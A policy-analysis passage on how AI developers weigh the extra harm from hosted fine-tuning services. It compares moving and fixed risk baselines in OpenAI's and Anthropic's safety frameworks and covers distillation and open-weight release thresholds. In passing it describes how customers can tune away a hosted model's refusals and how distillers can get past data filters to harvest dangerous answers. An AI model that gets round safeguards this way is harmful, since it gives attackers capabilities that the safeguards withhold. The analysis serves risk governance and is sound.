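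The agencies' proposed countermeasures also target ordinary access. The agencies want companies to watch for unusual patterns of use, share information about them and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an honest customer suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

Withholding the fine-tuning service would not reduce open-weight developers' access to chips or persuade them to filter their data. It might help them slightly if customers who lose the service move to open-weight models and contribute improvements, but nobody appears to have measured this.

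Hosted tuning could still narrow the gap through distillation. If Anthropic's classifiers kept exploit skills out of Kimi K3's training data, as The Decoder suggested, a distiller who got past such filters could collect the missing answers from a model that no longer refused after tuning. An open-weight model trained on those answers would make the skills available to everyone, including attackers who had never used the hosted service.

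Distillation could do more harm than direct misuse of the service. In the threshold example, open-weight models gain the dangerous skill after three months, which raises harm from 10 to 60 units a year. If distillation made this happen a month earlier, it would add about 4 units of harm, compared with 1.15 from attackers using the service directly. A host that offers tuning on a model with such a skill therefore has to watch for customers collecting answers in bulk, as well as customers asking how to carry out an attack.

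## Which baseline a developer should be compared with

The formula for $\Delta H$ compares a hosted fine-tuning service with whatever attackers could use today if the service didn't exist. This baseline moves, because $H_o$ rises whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. A fixed baseline compares the service with the tools people had in some chosen year. The same service can look harmless against the moving baseline and dangerous against the fixed one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used a mixture of the two.

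### One service measured both ways

Anthropic used a fixed baseline in its May 2025 report on safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted the extra harm from highly capable AI compared with a world in which attackers had only the kinds of tools available in 2023, so rivals' later releases do not change the count.

Three months later, OpenAI relied on a moving baseline when it decided to publish gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its researchers put more weight than in earlier releases on "differential harm", the change in malicious capability relative to existing technologies. On most of their biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers emphasized differential harm because a developer can do little about misuse after publishing the weights. That reason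 doesn't apply to hosted fine-tuning, where the host can still intervene.

To apply a fixed baseline to a hosted service, let $B$ be the yearly harm attackers would do with only the tools of the chosen year, and put it in place of $H_o$:

$$\Delta H_{\text{fixed}} = s\,[\,q(H_c - B) - (1-q)\,k\,B\,]$$

The table keeps the earlier invented values ($s = 0.5$, $q = 0.2$, $k = 0.1$) and sets $B$ at 2.

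| Situation | $H_o$ | $H_c$ | Change, moving baseline | Change, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tunable closed model is level with open-weight ones | 10 | 10 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| It is slightly ahead | 10 | 14 | 0 | +1.1 |
| It has a dangerous skill they lack | 10 | 60 | +4.6 | +5.7 |
| Open-weight models gain the same skill | 60 | 60 | −2.4 | +5.7 |

If the developer will accept at most one extra unit of harm a year, it can offer the service in every situation except the third under the moving baseline, but only in the first under the fixed baseline. The developer's service is the same in the third and fourth rows, yet the moving-baseline figure goes from the worst in the column to the best.

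The choice of year matters much less. An earlier year that lowers $B$ from 2 to 1 raises the fixed figure in the second row only from 1.1 to 1.3.

The moving figure predicts the effect of closing the service, which in the fourth row would add 2.4 units of harm. The fixed figure is a better guide to how dangerous the tuned model is, and so to how well the host should guard it. Anthropic used its standard this way, to judge whether its safeguards were strong enough. If the host in the fourth row let through one attacker in twenty instead of one in five, the fixed figure would fall from 5.7 to 1.4.

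The two baselines can give the same result. Tuning o4-mini in 2025 gave attackers little skill in biology that they couldn't get from gpt-oss, so the tuning service passed the comparison with open-weight models. It might also have passed a fixed test, because OpenAI judged the stronger o3 to be below its High threshold for biology, which it defines by comparison with the tools of 2021. The results differ once open-weight models exceed the fixed threshold, because a closed model that only matches them then fails the fixed test but still passes the comparison with open-weight models.

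### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025), the company's policy on severe risks, applies the two baselines at different stages. OpenAI uses the fixed one to decide whether a model is dangerous. A model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI also tracks a danger only if it is "net new" relative to older tools, one of five criteria that it says Meta's framework partly inspired.

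Rivals' models come in when OpenAI decides how well to guard a model that has crossed the threshold. Its safety advisers consider the risk that other companies' deployments already pose. A separate clause, headed "Marginal risk", covers a rival that releases a system with High or Critical capability (Critical is the level above High) without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements, provided that:

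- the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it;
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the new policy split safety experts, and described it as allowing the release of a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than this description because it concerns the level of safeguards and imposes conditions, though weaker requirements would make such a release easier.

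The third condition is hard to meet when the rival is another closed developer with good filters. But any working filter meets it when the rival is an open-weight developer, because attackers can run that developer's model with no safeguards. For hosted fine-tuning, the first condition is then almost the only constraint, and OpenAI does not define "meaningfully".

Open-weight models may already have triggered the clause for hacking. OpenAI's High level includes automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations, and GLM-5.3's attacks on current versions of Firefox seem to qualify. OpenAI decides whether they count as rigorous confirmation.

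OpenAI's framework calls for a new review if a change such as "enabling finetuning" makes the existing reports on a model no longer applicable. It also says that testers should match the access they expect attackers to have, but its example is fine-tuning a model before publishing the weights. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can train the model too, so by the same principle OpenAI should test what that training could achieve.

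These rules may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had classified Astra as its first model with Critical hacking capability.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, publicly summarizes the company's practices for the European Union's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI and for a Californian law. It keeps the 2021 comparison for biological and chemical weapons. For hacking, its lowest tier includes help equivalent to publicly available resources. That tier covers more as open-weight models improve, so the document again contains both a fixed baseline and a moving one. OpenAI also promises to consider a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses protections, which would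 presumably include a decision to let customers tune the model.

### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's original commitment was stricter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023 defined the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Anthropic said it might loosen these restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent.

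The October 2024 version already mixed a fixed baseline with one that changes over time. Anthropic (2024) assessed a model's help with weapons against "2023-level online resources", for an attacker with funding and up to a year. Its testers also had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to get information that greatly increased their ability to do catastrophic harm "relative to other available tools", which improve every year. For fine-tuning products, Anthropic was also to filter the training data for harmful content and check automatically that tuning hadn't weakened the model's refusals.

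Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version of July 8, 2026 separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic may therefore defend a decision with marginal risk analysis, which it defines as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

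If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, it must also explain how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

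Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk that rivals' models already pose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, paraphrases the excuse of adding little risk as "you should see the other guy".

OpenAI's clause limits how far the company can lower its safeguards, since they must stay stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's provisions mostly control who decides and what they must disclose. Neither sets a numerical limit on added risk. Anthropic's 2026 policy has no separate rule for hosted fine-tuning, although its recommendations on weapons apply to every use of the company's products. The policy still uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline when it defines help with novel weapons.

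### Ten steps of five per cent

A developer that compares itself only with the latest alternatives can approve a long series of small increases. If each step raises total risk by a share $r$, then after $n$ steps the risk has grown by a factor of

$$(1+r)^n$$

Ten steps of 5% compound to an increase of 63% ($1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$), yet each developer can truthfully report that it added only 5%. With a fixed baseline and a limit of 20%, the fourth step would exceed the limit by bringing the total increase to 21.6%.

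Imprecise tests make the problem worse. In biology, OpenAI's researchers found that the tuned gpt-oss performed within the margin of error of the best open-weight models, or slightly above them. If tests cannot reliably detect a 5% rise, each of ten successive rises of that size can look like no change. Comparing the tenth model with the first would reveal the combined rise.

The objection is weaker for hosted fine-tuning than for publishing weights, because a host can retire its service, while a published model stays in the baseline permanently. Suppose that each year a developer lets customers tune a model that raises risk 5% above what that year's open-weight models allow, and closes the previous year's service. The developer then adds 5% in any one year. Total risk may still rise by 63% over the decade, but open-weight releases cause most of that rise.

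If one host offers slightly more capability than the open-weight models, a second offers slightly more than the first, and so on, these increases add up, because attackers can choose the most capable service. Distillation can also make an increase permanent, even if the service that provided it is temporary.

### When open and closed developers cite each other

Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026. They argue that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, including in closed models. Conversely, OpenAI's clause allows a closed developer to relax its safeguards because of what others have released.

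These arguments can become circular. Suppose a closed developer lets customers tune a model with a new skill. An open-weight developer then publishes a model with the same skill, because attackers could already get it from the closed developer's service. The closed developer then loosens its checks, because the weights are public. Each developer was right about the alternatives when it decided, but neither publishing the weights nor loosening the checks would have been defensible at the start.

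A closed developer can fairly count published weights in its baseline, since nobody can withdraw them. An open-weight developer should count a closed model only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards. OpenAI's comparison favored gpt-oss because it used the version of o3 that didn't refuse. If o3's safeguards had worked perfectly, attackers would have had much less help from it, and gpt-oss would have added more to their capabilities.

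Careless hosting of closed models strengthens an open-weight developer's argument that its release adds little risk. If customers can easily train away a closed model's refusals and the host's filters miss the results, attackers can already use the model's dangerous skills, so those skills count as part of the baseline. A host with strong checks keeps its model's dangerous skills out of the baseline.

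### Why a fixed baseline can also mislead

Defenders of the moving baseline can still point to the fourth row of the table, where a service fails the fixed test even though closing it would increase harm. Almost any useful model will eventually help attackers more than the tools of 2023 did. Nearly every model will then fail the fixed test, so the test won't help a developer choose between them.

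Restricting fine-tuning may also just move users to open-weight models that nobody monitors. If every customer finds an equally dangerous substitute, the developer has given up revenue and oversight without reducing the risk.

Anthropic's argument about pausing is a stronger form of this reply, but it applies poorly to fine-tuning. A developer that stopped training new models could fall behind and lose its influence. It would give up far less by withholding one service. In late 2025 Anthropic offered customers only an old, small model to tune, and a year later it had one of the strongest models in the world. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument's conclusion, and it acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one careful developer pauses while careless ones keep advancing, has not yet arisen.

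The moving baseline has a flaw of its own, which is that developers usually apply it as if rivals would do the same whatever they decide. Suppose a service raises risk by 5%, and there is a chance $\rho$ that it prompts a rival to take a further step of the same size, which may prompt another. Leaving out compounding, the expected increase is

$$\frac{5\%}{1-\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ the first step is responsible for 10%, and with $\rho = 0.8$ for 25%. Nobody has measured $\rho$, but it is unlikely to be zero once a developer has a clause that refers to its rivals' safeguards.

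Much of the dispute depends on who is deciding. A single developer can't undo other companies' releases, so it has good reason to use the existing alternatives as its baseline. But a government can set rules for all developers, and if it judged each one only against the others, it would treat behaviour it could change as unavoidable.

### Caps, joint rules and absolute thresholds

One remedy for the small steps is to cap their total. The open-weight framework comes close to this by advising developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold for release. It also calls for retesting a model whenever its release method changes, a rule that would suit a company about to open a model to fine-tuning.

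An industry-wide cap would be hard to run. Nobody can measure society's total risk to within 5%, and a few open-weight releases could use up the whole allowance. Closed developers would then have to withhold services that made no difference to the total risk.

A developer could more easily keep a running total for itself. Suppose it opens four tuning services in a year, each adding 0.3 units of harm over the current alternatives. Each service would stay under a limit of one unit, but together they would exceed it by adding 1.2. When open-weight models catch up with a service, the developer could subtract that service's harm from the total, unless distillation from the service had sped up their progress. This keeps the moving baseline realistic while still counting the developer's earlier decisions.

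Joint rules address users who would otherwise switch to a rival service. In the third row of the table, the service adds 4.6 units. If a rival host offered an equally capable model with equally weak checks, and everyone who lost one service switched to the other, one developer withdrawing alone would prevent none of the 4.6 units, but both withdrawing would prevent all of them until open-weight models caught up.

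Both companies say they want collective arrangements. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for frontier developers to act jointly and for governments to change developers' incentives. OpenAI has also promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do. If it has strong evidence that all of them can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay its models until it can. That commitment covers only models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, so skill at hacking or biology alone would not trigger it. Anthropic has also made a broader commitment that could matter sooner for fine-tuning. If a competitor introduces a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at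 similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. A better way of auditing tuned models might qualify, and competitors' behaviour would then raise standards.

Closed developers cannot withdraw weights that are already public, even by agreeing on joint rules, and Moonshot or Z.AI could still release the weights of a model with the next dangerous skill. Joint rules would have to include the open-weight developers to prevent the situation in the fourth row of the table.

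Under an absolute threshold, a developer judges whether the risk is acceptable without comparing it with rivals or past years. Companies have defined how large a harm must be to concern them. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its 2026 summary uses a much lower bar, which includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident. OpenAI gives no maximum acceptable probability for either level of harm. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, nobody can yet make confident quantitative estimates of catastrophic risk from AI-assisted weapons, so the report used a largely qualitative standard.

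### A lower threshold for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.AI propose a threshold that depends on how much control the developer keeps over the model. They would count an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model. They would judge an open-weight model by the most capability a well-resourced attacker could extract through fine-tuning, and a closed model by how it performs with its safeguards in place.

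A tunable closed model belongs between a closed model without tuning and an open-weight model. Fine-tuning services can override a hosted model's refusals, according to the framework, so a host shouldn't count those refusals as a safeguard. It can count filters and account checks that still work after tuning. Suppose a closed model without tuning became too dangerous to offer at a score of 100 on some test, and an open-weight model at 80. The limit for a tunable closed model might then be 95 with excellent filters and 82 with poor ones.

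In this scheme the threshold also depends on what society can withstand. A model that is too dangerous one year could be acceptable a few years later if defences had improved enough. For hacking, defenders can raise the threshold by patching software. For biology, where defences take longer to build, the threshold would probably have to stay low for years, even if open-weight models had already passed it.
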